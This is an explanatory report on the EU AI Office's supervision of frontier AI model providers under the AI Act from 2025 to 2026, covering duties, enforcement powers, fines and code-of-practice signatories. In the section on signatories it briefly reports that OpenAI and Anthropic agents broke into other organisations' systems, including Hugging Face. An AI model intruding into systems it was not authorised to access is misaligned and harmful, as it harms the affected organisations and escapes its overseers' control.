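# What the EU AI Office did to supervise frontier AI providers, August 2025 to December 2026

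## What can the AI Office require of frontier AI companies, and since when?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions have started to apply in stages since then. Most of the text covers AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. One chapter covers the large models inside those products and places duties on "providers", the companies that develop the models and put them on the EU market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all providers. The Act applies to them even though their headquarters are in California, because it also covers providers outside the EU, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

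The AI Office, which supervises these companies, is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, not a separate agency. Under Article 3(47) of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the office is a "function" of the Commission, and every mention of it in the Act means the Commission. The office's staff hold the meetings, read the documents and assess the models, but the Commission makes the formal decisions, including those on fines.

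The Commission also has sole authority over general-purpose models, so a frontier company does not face 27 national regulators over the same model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) contrasts this with EU data protection law, which national authorities enforce and where critics have found some of those authorities understaffed and inconsistent. Christoph thought the AI Office was badly under-resourced for its mandate.

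The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the articles that classify models, set out providers' duties, give the Commission its powers over models and fix the fines, or the dates for any of these. It made more peripheral changes to how the Commission assesses codes of practice and to the office's competence over AI systems, and it newly entitled the office to "adequate resources", subject to the EU budget procedure.

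### Which models the duties cover

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. The definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. It contains no number, but the Commission's guidelines add a working test, summarised in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*: the model can generate language, and its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

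Different parts of the Act apply to AI models and AI systems. A model becomes a system when a company adds other components, such as a user interface, as the European Commission explains in its answers to common questions. For example, the Grok chatbot is a system that includes the model that writes its replies. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text, and the rules for models and systems both apply to them.

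Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. This is risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and can spread widely, either because many people and businesses use the model or because of its foreseeable effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's examples include chemical and biological incidents, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI, according to its announcement carried by the Dutch site 1848 as *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

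Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model can enter this class in two ways. It may have high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the guideline figure for an ordinary general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate a model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement.

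The 10^25 threshold is therefore not decisive. A provider above it may try to show that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025), and a provider below it may still face the systemic-risk obligations. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission says the threshold is under review, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25.

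### What providers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four basic duties under *Article 53* of the EU AI Act. It must document how it trained and tested the model and provide that documentation to the AI Office on request. It must give businesses that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, using the AI Office's template. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

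For models with systemic risk the provider must also notify the Commission, and Article 55, whose wording Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces, adds four further duties:

- test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they arise from developing the model, releasing it or using it;
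- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
- protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

Both articles are worded broadly and don't specify how much testing or documentation is enough. Much of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, drawn up by independent experts and published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers that sign the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while those that don't must satisfy the Commission by "alternative adequate means". Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance; only a harmonised European standard would do that.

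### Three dates

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law firm WSGR gives all three dates in an alert of 3 August 2026 and notes that the Omnibus did not affect the start of enforcement.

The one-year gap was deliberate. During that year, model providers had binding duties and the AI Office could ask questions and receive information, but the Commission could not compel answers or fine them.

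The third date depends on the model, not the company, so one company can be under two regimes at once. This would be true of a company that released one model in May 2025 and a stronger one in October 2025, both trained with more than 10^25 operations.

| Period | Model released in May 2025 | Model released in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to 1 August 2026 | Provider still has time to comply | Duties apply; the Commission cannot compel |
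| 2 August 2026 to 1 August 2027 | Provider still has time to comply | Duties apply; the Commission can enforce |
| From 2 August 2027 | Duties apply; the Commission can enforce | Duties apply; the Commission can enforce |

In December 2026 the Commission could demand the October model's safety documentation and fine the company if it failed to produce it. The company would have eight more months to comply for the May model, regardless of how many people were using it. WSGR advises providers to assess each model separately and document their reasoning.

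The grace period matters less over time because frontier companies release new models every few months, and each release leaves a smaller share of use on the older ones. It also does not exempt AI systems built on older models from the Act's bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation, which apply regardless of when a system reached the market.

The European Commission treats a model as covered when a company launches it publicly, builds it into its own system, or uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. The date a model reaches the market can therefore take some thought to determine.

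### The powers, from mildest to most severe

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to:

1. request documents and information from a provider (Article 91);
2. evaluate a model, and demand access to it for that purpose (Article 92);
3. require the provider to comply with its duties or to reduce a systemic risk (Article 93);
4. require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it (Article 93);
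5. fine the provider (Article 101).

In most cases the Commission will probably use the first four powers in the escalating sequence Christoph describes, but the European Commission's *Article 93* makes only one step depend on an earlier one. The Commission can require measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. Restriction, withdrawal and recall need to meet only the general test that the measure is "necessary and appropriate".

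Under the same article, the Commission may require a provider to comply with Article 53 and with Article 54, which requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Oddly, the article does not mention Article 55, which sets the testing, incident and security duties for the most capable models. On this wording, the Commission must carry out an evaluation before it can require a company to do more about systemic risk. It could still fine the company for breaching Article 55, because the article on fines covers infringements of the Act's relevant provisions generally.

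Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a provider take measures, but a provider that does not comply risks a fine.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the model has systemic risk, the provider can use the dialogue to offer commitments, such as adding safeguards against a particular misuse. The Commission may then adopt a decision that makes those commitments binding and declares that there are no further grounds for action. This lets the company avoid an imposed measure and gives the Commission enforceable commitments without a long dispute. Christoph compares the mechanism to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by offering remedies, without a formal finding of infringement.

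It remains a little unclear how enforceable the promise is. For AI systems, the Omnibus expressly made breach of a binding commitment a ground for a fine and allowed the AI Office to reopen the case. The older provisions on models have no equivalent wording, so the Commission would have to treat a broken commitment as falling under one of the existing grounds for a fine.

The structured dialogue is separate from the technical compliance dialogues, which are informal exchanges that the AI Office has held with providers since 2025 about how they meet their duties. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a short answer about what would change in August 2026, the European Commission calls these informal dialogues a "first tool of choice". It expected to continue and perhaps intensify them, and to use its formal powers where they proved insufficient.

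### Fines

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to providers with turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines, all with the same ceiling, on four grounds: infringing the Act's relevant provisions; ignoring an information request or answering it with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information; failing to carry out a measure under Article 93; and refusing access to a model for an evaluation. A company can therefore face the maximum fine for its conduct during an inquiry even if its model turns out to be sound. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must also send the provider its preliminary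 findings and hear the reply before imposing a fine. When it sets the amount, it considers the gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the provider has made, including those in the code of practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The office's powers over AI systems now go further in some respects than its powers over models. The Omnibus made it the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and regulated products. When supervising these systems, it can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and impose daily penalties until a company complies. The articles on models give it no right to enter premises.

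The Commission also supervises some of these companies under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms and search engines. The DSA's strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated as very large. These services must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society and undergo audits. Fines can reach 6% of turnover, twice the maximum for model providers. If an AI system is part of such a service, those DSA assessments and audits are the first way to examine it, though the AI Office keeps its powers under the AI Act.

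## What did the AI Office receive and do in the year before it could compel anyone?

From August 2025, the European Commission could formally decide which models belonged in the systemic-risk class, either by ruling on a provider's objections or by designating a model itself, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), dated 18 July. It could not compel answers or impose fines until August 2026.

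The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so they are the best guide to how notification works.

### Notifying a model

A provider must notify the Commission once a model's training passes 10^25 operations, or once the provider knows that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the notice to arrive without delay and within two weeks.

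The earlier trigger probably matters more in practice. Companies reserve computing power well before they train a large model, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then, which can be long before the model is finished. If it is below, the company should keep track of the total during training and after release, because later work on the model can raise the total above the threshold.

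Besides the main run, providers should count any other computation that adds to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the use of other models to generate training data, unless those data are publicly accessible. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Safety testing does not count. If a company plans a main run of 8 × 10^24 operations and will use another 3 × 10^24 to generate private training data, the main run alone is under the threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the company must notify.

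The notice can be short. It should give the estimated amount of computation to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached that estimate, including any approximations. The AI Office learns from it that a model is coming and roughly how large the training effort is, but not what the model can do or how the provider is testing it.

One notice can also cover several products. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same main training run as a single model, whatever its name. In its answers to common questions, the Commission explains that it chose this rule for legal certainty, because nobody has yet found a good way to say when a modified model becomes a new one. So a product released in 2026 may still have until August 2027 to comply if it descends from a model that was on the market before 2 August 2025. The grace period may therefore matter more than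 the pace of releases suggests. Outsiders often cannot tell whether it applies to a product, because that may depend on unpublished details of the training.

A company that significantly modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself, and it has a duty to notify if the modified model has systemic risk. The Commission's rough test for a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. It thinks few modifications currently reach that level.

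The first notifications were due by 16 August 2025, from any company that on 2 August had already trained, was training or was planning a systemic-risk model for release after that date. The Commission first took notifications by e-mail, according to an earlier copy of its page for providers, and later moved them to a secure platform called EU SEND.

### Arguing a model out of the class

A provider can use the notice to argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, which would normally try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, using benchmark results or, if training is not finished, forecasts of them. The Commission strongly advises providers to include details such as the parameter count, the training methods and the tools the model is expected to use. It then assesses whether the arguments "manifestly"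 call the presumption into question.

The standard rises as the technology advances, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The provider of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations would have a poor case that the model lacks these capabilities if the leading models had used about the same amount, and a better one after they had moved well ahead.

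The Commission's position is that a model with strong safeguards still presents systemic risk, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. A provider therefore cannot have its model removed from the systemic-risk class by arguing that the model refuses dangerous requests, but it can cite those refusals to show how it meets its duties under Article 55.

Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft of the decision and give it access to the file. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if it learns that the information behind the decision was substantially wrong or incomplete.

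### Designation by the Commission

If the Commission learns of a model that a provider should have notified it about, it can designate the model itself. From August 2026, it can also fine the provider for failing to notify it. It can designate a model below the computation threshold only if it finds, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. These criteria include how autonomously a model can act and what tools it can use.

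| How the model enters the class | When the extra duties begin | How the provider can object |
|---|---|---|
| The provider notifies it | When the model meets the condition | With arguments in the notice |
| The Commission designates a model that the provider failed to notify | When the model met the condition, so possibly in the past | Article 52 has no reassessment procedure for this case |
| The Commission designates a model under Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the provider | By asking for a reassessment after six months, with new reasons |

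Designating models does not seem to have been a priority in the first year. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026), a February report for the regulatory news service MLex, describes an internal Commission document. According to that document, the Commission had put off further rules on the criteria for designation and was concentrating on other matters, including the procedural rules for general-purpose models. This account is second-hand, and the delay would not have stopped the Commission from using the criteria already in Annex XIII.

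Much of the research was available by then. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had published six reports in October 2025, covering the computation thresholds, the use of safety benchmarks and whether a model's reach should count towards systemic risk, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

The scientific panel, whose alerts can also lead to a designation, probably played little part. The Commission said in its announcement at the end of July 2026, carried by 1848, that the panel had "recently" held its first meeting.

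### The list that has not appeared

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. By early December 2026 there was no sign of an official list or any designation decision. The Commission had not disclosed how many notifications it had received or which companies had sent them.

The AI Office almost certainly received some notifications. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* gives notification as an example of what providers owed during the first year and adds that the office had "received information" from them. By August 2026, the office also had some idea of which companies provided models with systemic risk. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office's first formal requests, sent that month, put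 additional questions to those companies. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm, Prighter, represents model providers in the EU.

Article 52 may explain the delay, since it sets no deadline for the list and makes it subject to the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information. Because companies must notify before training is finished, a complete list could reveal models that they have not announced. Confidentiality seems a less convincing reason for leaving out every model, including those that companies already sell and advertise under their own names.

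Without the list, outsiders have almost no way to check whether companies have met the notification duty. If a company never sent a notice, only the company and the Commission would know. Businesses that build products on a model also have no official source for whether the model's provider owes the additional safety duties.

### Safety frameworks and model reports

Notifications contain little about safety, so the AI Office has to learn about it from other documents. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the code of practice send the Office a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how the company as a whole assesses and manages systemic risk, and a Model Report, which covers how it has done so for a particular model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, both are submitted through EU SEND, which is also used for notifications,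 incident reports and non-signatories' accounts of how they intend to comply.

These documents are central to how the office supervises signatories. In *AI Office invites providers to sign GPAI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement for these companies on whether they follow the code. The office has to find vague frameworks, and companies that don't follow their own, mainly by reading what the companies send and asking about it.

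Under Commitment 8 of the code, for example, a company's framework must describe how the company assigns four responsibilities for systemic risk internally: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The company must also give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

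The code's commitment on allocating responsibility for risk was not clear enough to apply without help. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published on 28 October 2026, analyses how to interpret the commitment and gives companies a detailed checklist. It identifies the division of responsibilities as the point that most needs clarification. When the study came out, the code was more than 15 months old, and companies had been submitting frameworks without that checklist.

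Almost none of this material is public. The Commission must keep what it receives confidential, and EU SEND is built for that purpose. Several frontier companies publish safety frameworks and reports on new models on their websites, but readers cannot tell how closely these match what the AI Office received. The Commission has not disclosed how many frameworks and model reports it received, whether they arrived on time, or whether it found them adequate.

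### The dialogues

The AI Office also used technical compliance dialogues with providers to assess compliance and answer questions. These took place between technical staff, and a provider could start one while still training a model. The Commission encouraged providers to start this early, partly so that compliance problems would not delay a release.

It also said it would be lenient at first. If a provider had not fully implemented the code straight away, the Commission would assume good faith and work with it towards full compliance. Providers that expected difficulties were to contact the office and explain how and when they would comply. The Commission promised particular consideration for companies releasing their first model with systemic risk, and acknowledged that outside evaluators were still developing their methods.

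There is little evidence of how the dialogues went. The Commission has not named the companies involved, said how many meetings took place or cited any practice that a provider changed as a result. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the year much as the Commission does, as one of supporting implementation, receiving information and holding dialogues.

Two accounts come from people closer to the process. Mätzler, drawing on the firm's own work for providers, calls the approach before August 2026 "very cooperative". *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon as saying the company had "collaborated closely" with the Commission on implementing the Act. Mätzler and Duff Gordon both had reasons to stay on good terms with the office, and neither described what the companies had to change.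 Their remarks are good evidence of the year's tone but little evidence of its results.

### The signatories' group

The dialogues were with individual companies. The companies that signed the code also set up the Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to deal with questions common to all of them. It is meant to help them apply the code consistently, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has published the taskforce's rules of procedure and a list of its members.

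The page lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It lists xAI as a signatory of the safety and security chapter only. Most of the 21 are much smaller than the companies named here, and the safety chapter is relevant only to the few with models in the systemic-risk class.

The group held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, two weeks before enforcement began. The digital-policy project CADE summarises the meeting in *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The AI Office discussed how risk assessments could use information about how people use models and how the models behave after release, to complement the tests done before release. The meeting also covered web crawling and how copyright holders can reserve their rights.

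This is a sensible subject for such a group because companies hold most of the data on how people use their models, and the office would otherwise have to ask each of them separately. The group also lets companies discuss with their regulator how it should interpret the rules. That is normal for a code of practice, but it makes it more important that outsiders can see what the participants agree on.

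### Guidance and preparation

The AI Office also spent much of the year explaining the rules. The Commission issued templates for the public summary of training data and, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, for incident reports. The code came with a form for documenting models. In October 2025 the Commission opened a help desk and an information website (European Commission, *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform*, 2025).

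The Commission says that before August 2026 it set up the structures and expertise the office needed to use its powers. At the end of July it announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser to support its work, including model testing. It also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers inside AI companies and another for businesses that want to report the provider of a model they build on. Until then the office had depended heavily on what providers chose to tell it.

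### Was a cooperative year justified?

Much of the case for the Commission's approach is that the law left it little choice but to persuade companies to talk. The rules were also very new. The code appeared on 10 July 2025 and the guidelines on 18 July, about two weeks before the duties began, and companies had to turn broad phrases about systemic risk into procedures for testing and security. A company that can ask questions while training a model may fix a problem before release, whereas a fine comes afterwards.

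The office was also small. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In that position, the office needed to learn from the companies before it could judge them. Christoph accepts that the collaborative phase served its purpose, but warned in May 2026 that the office could lose its credibility if it kept relying on informal engagement after August.

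The objection is that companies had binding duties for a year and faced no penalty for ignoring them. The public summaries of training data are one of the few ways to test this, because anyone can look for them. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, did so at the start of August 2026. It found 39 summaries and believes another 20 models should have had one, not counting models that have until 2027 to comply (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). If that is right, perhaps a third of the summaries due were missing a year after the duty began.

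The count is preliminary and depends on the group's judgement of which models needed a summary. It covers all general-purpose models, not just those at the frontier, so it is little evidence of whether the largest companies were testing their models properly. AIAL also observed that many more providers had published summaries by the time enforcement began. Some may have waited for the Commission to gain its powers, while others may have needed the time.

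It is also unclear whether a company could later be fined for a breach committed during that year. In its guidelines, the Commission says it will enforce the rules, with fines, against providers that are "not fully compliant" on 2 August 2026. A company that ignored its duties for eleven months and began complying in July would seem to be safe. The Commission considers how long an infringement lasted when it sets a fine, but the guidelines do not settle whether the months before August count for a company still in breach that month.

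The cooperative approach is easiest to defend for the safety duties in Article 55, where companies, evaluators and the office were all still working out what good practice looked like. It is much harder to defend for simple duties, since a company does not need months of dialogue to report how much computation it plans to use or to publish a summary using a template. The Commission draws this distinction in its answers to common questions, where it calls notification "straightforward" and expects providers to send notices "without any further delay". The Commission could also have published the list of models with systemic risk without any enforcement powers, and this would have let outsiders check at least whether providers had sent their notices.

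## Were companies that refused or only partly signed the code treated differently?

In July 2025 the Commission told AI companies that signing the code of practice would earn them more trust, and that those that didn't sign could expect more questions. By December 2026 the two companies under the most visible pressure from the AI Office were OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed the whole code. Their case is unusual because their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems in summer 2026. There is little evidence about other companies, mainly because the Commission has named hardly any of those it questioned.

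### Who has signed

The first public list, on 1 August 2025, had 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). A newsletter item, *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, counted 29 early in 2026. A copy of the European Commission's page from 9 September 2026 has 21 full signatories:

- Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI;
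- AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

xAI appears separately, as a signatory of the safety and security chapter only. Even if the earlier count of 29 included xAI, at least seven companies left the list during 2026. The Commission's page gives no reason. The departures don't seem to include any major developer, since all seven companies that Euronews named in August 2025 are still there. Some of the smaller firms may have found that they were not providers of general-purpose models at all, in which case they had no duties for the code to help with.

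The European Commission says that most providers of the most advanced models have signed the code. The main exceptions are xAI, which signed only one chapter, and Meta and the Chinese developers, which did not sign.

### What a signature changes in law

Signatories and non-signatories have the same duties under the AI Act, from the same dates, but they can show compliance in different ways. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. If the Commission asks a signatory how it manages systemic risk, the company can show that it follows the relevant measures in the code, without having to argue that those measures are good enough.

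The benefit depends on following the code. Signing only signals an intention to follow it, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

Signing the code does not give a company immunity. It creates no presumption of compliance, so the Commission does not have to assume that the company complied and then prove otherwise. A company that follows the code still has a strong argument, because the Commission endorsed the measures. But the Commission can still check whether the company carried them out, and use all its powers if it did not.

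A company cannot be fined merely for breaking a promise in the code, because the grounds for fines in Article 101 all come from the Act. A signatory that skips one of the code's measures can still argue that it met the underlying duty another way, though it would have to explain why it had promised something else.

Commitments in the code can also affect the size of a fine, though Article 101 does not say how much they should count. They would presumably reduce the fine for a company that kept most of its commitments and failed on one, but it is hard to see why they should do so for a company that signed the code and then ignored it.

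Signing the safety chapter also has a disadvantage for a company, because the AI Office can use the company's framework and model reports to compare what it promised with what it did. If a company wrote that it would run a certain test before each release and then released a model without running it, the office has that promise in writing. A company that didn't sign may have given the office much less to compare.

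### What a non-signatory must do instead

The Act sets no format or deadline for demonstrating "alternative adequate means" of compliance. In its guidelines, the Commission partly addresses this by asking non-signatories to report to the AI Office how they intend to comply.

In the same guidelines, the European Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the code. For example, if the code calls for one protection against model theft and a non-signatory uses another, the company would explain what its protection does and why it meets the Act's requirement of adequate cybersecurity. This is more work than following the code, but it allows a better method that the code's drafters did not think of.

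The code therefore matters even to companies that reject it. Mätzler, the lawyer whose firm represents providers, infers from the AI Office's first formal requests that it expects companies to have signed the code or to comply with "its three chapters another way". That goes a little further than the law, which requires a non-signatory to comply with the Act and in principle lets it show this without matching every part of the code. But the code is the only detailed standard that the Commission has endorsed, so in practice a company will have to justify each departure from it.

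The guidelines also warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models than signatories do, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out. Christoph adds that non-signatories will need to provide more detail. The Commission's reason is that it knows less about how these companies comply. On that reasoning, the extra requests replace the documents and explanations that signatories have already provided, so a non-signatory that volunteered the same information should receive fewer of them.

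### OpenAI and Anthropic: the whole code

OpenAI announced on 11 July 2025, the day after the code was published, that it intended to sign, citing its commitment to providing secure and accessible models to Europeans. Anthropic said the same on 21 July, stating that the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability and fitted the company's existing policy for managing the risks of its most capable models.

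Google signed but warned that the Act and the code risked slowing AI development in Europe, which is close to what Meta said when it refused. Signing is therefore weak evidence that a company likes the rules. The company may have decided that following the code was the easiest way to deal with them.

OpenAI continued to stress its cooperation. At the end of July 2026, two days before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that the company had set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. That same month, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had got into the systems of three other organisations.

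Both companies then gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a report that the Commission had asked both companies for more information about the incidents.

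On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not confirmed any investigation or found that either company had broken the law. But both companies had received formal questions despite their signatures and voluntary documents.

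### xAI: one chapter out of three

xAI, the developer of Grok, announced at the end of July 2025 that it would sign the safety and security chapter because it supported AI safety. It called other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation and described the copyright provisions as overreach.

xAI made an unusual choice by signing only the safety and security chapter, the most demanding of the three. That chapter has ten commitments, ranging from risk assessment to incident reports, while the transparency and copyright chapters have one each. Like OpenAI, xAI can rely on the code for its safety duties, and it must give the AI Office a framework and model reports.

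xAI did not sign the transparency and copyright chapters, so for those it is in the same position as a company that refused to sign the code. According to the European Commission's page, xAI must demonstrate compliance in both areas through alternative adequate means.

To meet the transparency requirements, signatories can use the code's Model Documentation Form, while xAI can use its own format if it contains what the Act requires.

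Copyright is harder because the Act says little about what a provider's copyright policy should contain. The code is more specific. Signatories agree, among other things, not to get around paywalls when they collect training data, to obey the standard files that websites use to turn crawlers away, to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and to give rights holders a way to complain. xAI doesn't have to adopt these measures, but it must explain how its own policy achieves compliance, and the Commission will probably ask about the same problems.

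Every provider must publish a summary of its training content, and signing the code does not replace that duty. The requirement therefore applied both to OpenAI, which signed, and to xAI, which rejected the copyright chapter.

There is no public evidence that the Commission treated xAI more strictly under the AI Act because it signed only one chapter. The Commission did pursue Grok's outputs, but under the Digital Services Act, which applies the same way whether or not a company has signed the code.

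### Meta: a refusal

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. He also said Europe was "heading down the wrong path" on AI.

The complaint about scope has some merit. The code turns broad duties into specific procedures, and a company could reasonably think that the Act does not require all of them. Signing would invite the Commission to monitor whether the company follows those procedures. A company that does not sign keeps more freedom to choose its methods, and it can argue for a narrower reading of the Act without having to reconcile that reading with commitments it made under the code.

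The complaint about uncertainty is weaker as a reason for refusing to sign, because the Act's vague duties apply to Meta either way. Signatories know which measures the Commission considers adequate, while Meta has to wait for the Commission to assess its alternatives. The refusal makes more sense if Meta thought the code's requirements were clear but too burdensome.

Meta, like any non-signatory, was asked in the guidelines to tell the AI Office how it would comply with the Act. Neither Meta nor the Commission seems to have published such a report, and the Commission has not said whether it received one. Euractiv asked Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them. None had replied when it published *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* on 26 August 2026, so Meta's silence does not indicate whether it was contacted.

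### The Chinese developers

No major Chinese developer appears on the Commission's list. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, in a copy from March 2026, names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as companies that had not signed. Unlike Meta, they do not appear to have explained their decisions publicly.

This is a significant gap in the code's coverage, because Chinese companies release many of the strongest downloadable models. A European business can run such a model on its own computers without contacting the developer. The developer is still a provider under the Act if it put the model on the EU market, and the Commission's guidelines count uploading it to a public repository as one way of doing that.

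The open-source exemption covers both documentation and the requirement to appoint an EU representative, unless the model has systemic risk. The AI Office may therefore find it hardest to learn about models whose developers have no European office, no representative and no commitments under the code.

The Commission has at least tried to question some of these companies. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said in an October 2026 interview that several Chinese firms had received formal demands for information, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The article does not name the firms or describe any replies.

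The threat of a fine may matter less to a developer with few customers or assets in the EU. An order to withdraw a model would also have less effect if users have already downloaded it than if it runs only on the company's own servers, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

| Company | Chapters signed | Formal information requests under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | All three | Virkkunen named both as recipients |
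| xAI | Safety and security | Not known |
| Meta | None | Not known |
| Chinese developers | None found on the list | Several received one; names not public |

### Did non-signatories face closer scrutiny?

The Commission sent its first formal requests in the last week of August 2026. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider received one, because the Commission had already been in "very close dialogue" with some over the previous months. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, cites a report by the news agency Agence Europe that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal exchange with the AI Office.

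Both accounts suggest that the Commission chose recipients by how much they had talked to it rather than by whether they had signed the code. A company that rejected the code could still have held technical compliance dialogues with the office, and a small signatory might hardly have spoken to it.

Signatories and companies in dialogue with the office are probably largely the same companies. Signatories of the safety chapter have to submit documents that often lead to further discussion, and all signatories can meet the office through their taskforce. If companies in dialogue received fewer requests, signatories as a group probably did too. That would be consistent with the promise in the guidelines, even if nobody at the Commission considered who had signed when deciding where to send requests.

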